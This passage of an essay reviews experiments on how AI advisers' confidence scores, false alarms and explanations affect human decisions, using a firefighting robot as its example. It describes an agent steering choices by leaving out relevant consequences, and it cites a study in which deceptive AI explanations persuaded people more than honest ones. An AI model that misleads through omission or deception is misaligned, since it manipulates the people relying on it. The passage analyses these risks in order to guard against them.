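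The experiments on uncertainty tested simpler displays, usually of how likely an answer was to be right. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. But nobody saw recommendations without confidence scores, so the improvement may not have come from the scores. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but did not improve their decisions. A leader who sees a score of 70% can learn how often such warnings are right but still can't tell whether this one is.

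More detail about uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with a language model more often when it marked its uncertainty word by word. A single rating for the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. When the model rated each relation between facts, people checked less themselves and may have treated the ratings as a substitute.

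The effect on decision time is less clear. In the first army experiment, the report's age, a crude sign of uncertainty, did not reliably change how long people took. In *Raising the Stakes*, people who took longer were more likely to keep their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, but also more likely to reject its correct advice.

People may also stop admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although most of the advice was wrong. For a rescue leader, the equivalent of answering "I don't know" is to wait for another sensor reading. The robot can remind the leader of that option and explain how waiting would affect the outcome: "If you wait from minute 6 to minute 8 for a better picture, my chance of being in time falls from 90%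 to 70%."

### Living with false alarms

Even a perfectly calibrated robot should give many false alarms when missing a real danger does much more harm than a needless deployment. If the danger at the stairwell is real, redirecting the robot at once saves 2 people on average, but interrupting the search loses an average of 0.5 people either way. Redirecting the robot is therefore worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 25%. When the probability is just above that threshold, about three in four warnings are false.

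A leader who counts false alarms without knowing this may stop listening to a good robot. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld feedback during their main task because people react strongly to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every answer. With book reviews, where the AI's mistakes were mostly easy to see, participants most often reported ignoring its help. The researchers suggest that participants had learned to rely on the AI less, but did not test this.

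Neither study measured how one false alarm changes a person's response to the next warning. When the predicted effect is delayed, the change probably depends on whether the leader followed the false alarm. A leader who ignored it sees that nothing happened and has a reason to ignore the next one, while a leader who followed it may believe that the order worked and become more willing to follow the robot.

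The robot can reduce both mistakes by stating the probability with each warning and reporting afterwards what its sensors found. For example, it could report, "The corridor was cool when I arrived, so you probably didn't need me." This is unflattering to the robot, but it gives the leader evidence they couldn't get from seeing that the stairwell was clear.

### Choosing which consequences to mention

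An agent can steer a decision without saying anything false, by leaving out relevant facts. For example, an order for a robot to go to the stairs looks obviously right if the robot mentions only the people there, but reckless if it mentions only the victim upstairs.

Palod and colleagues tested one-sided and balanced arguments on 125 people, who judged an AI's answers to mathematics and science exam questions. Most of the questions were too hard for the participants to solve, and half of the AI's answers were wrong.

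| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw balanced arguments were no more accurate than people who saw the full reasoning (60.4% in both groups). This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that only balanced arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw balanced arguments did accept the fewest wrong answers, which matters most when following a bad forecast does more harm than rejecting a good one. However, each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance. People found the one-sided argument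 helpful more often (83% of the time, against 72%).

Bansal and colleagues explained the AI's two most likely answers instead of only one. People agreed with the AI less when its confidence was low, but they were not reliably more accurate overall.

More forceful arguments can do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on the AI when it gave explanations, largely because they accepted more of its wrong predictions. The most persuasive version also slowed them down considerably, which would leave a rescue leader less time to intervene. An agent that deliberately misleads is even more dangerous. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations of news headlines and trivia persuaded people more than honest ones.

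None of these experiments compared explaining only harms with explaining only benefits. The firefighting study by Verhagen and colleagues always presented both, so it can't show how one-sided explanations would affect people's decisions. A test could give every leader the same fire and the same forecast, and vary only which consequences the robot mentions. If leaders who heard only the harms redirected the robot more often than the other leaders did in fires where it should have kept searching, the one-sided explanation would be the cause.

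Until such tests exist, the fire service can decide before any fire which outcomes the robot must report, such as harm to residents, victims and firefighters. The robot would report these outcomes for every option over the same period, supplying the figures but not choosing which outcomes to include.

To give a balanced explanation, a robot should report every risk above a set size, such as an expected loss of 0.1 people. This is better than listing equal numbers of good and bad consequences, which can make a trivial benefit look comparable to a serious harm. If there is a 5% chance that a ceiling falls on three firefighters, the expected loss is 0.15, so the robot has to report the risk. The threshold has to apply to the total risk from each cause, because if the robot counted the ceilings of two rooms separately, each risk might be only 0.075 and go unreported.
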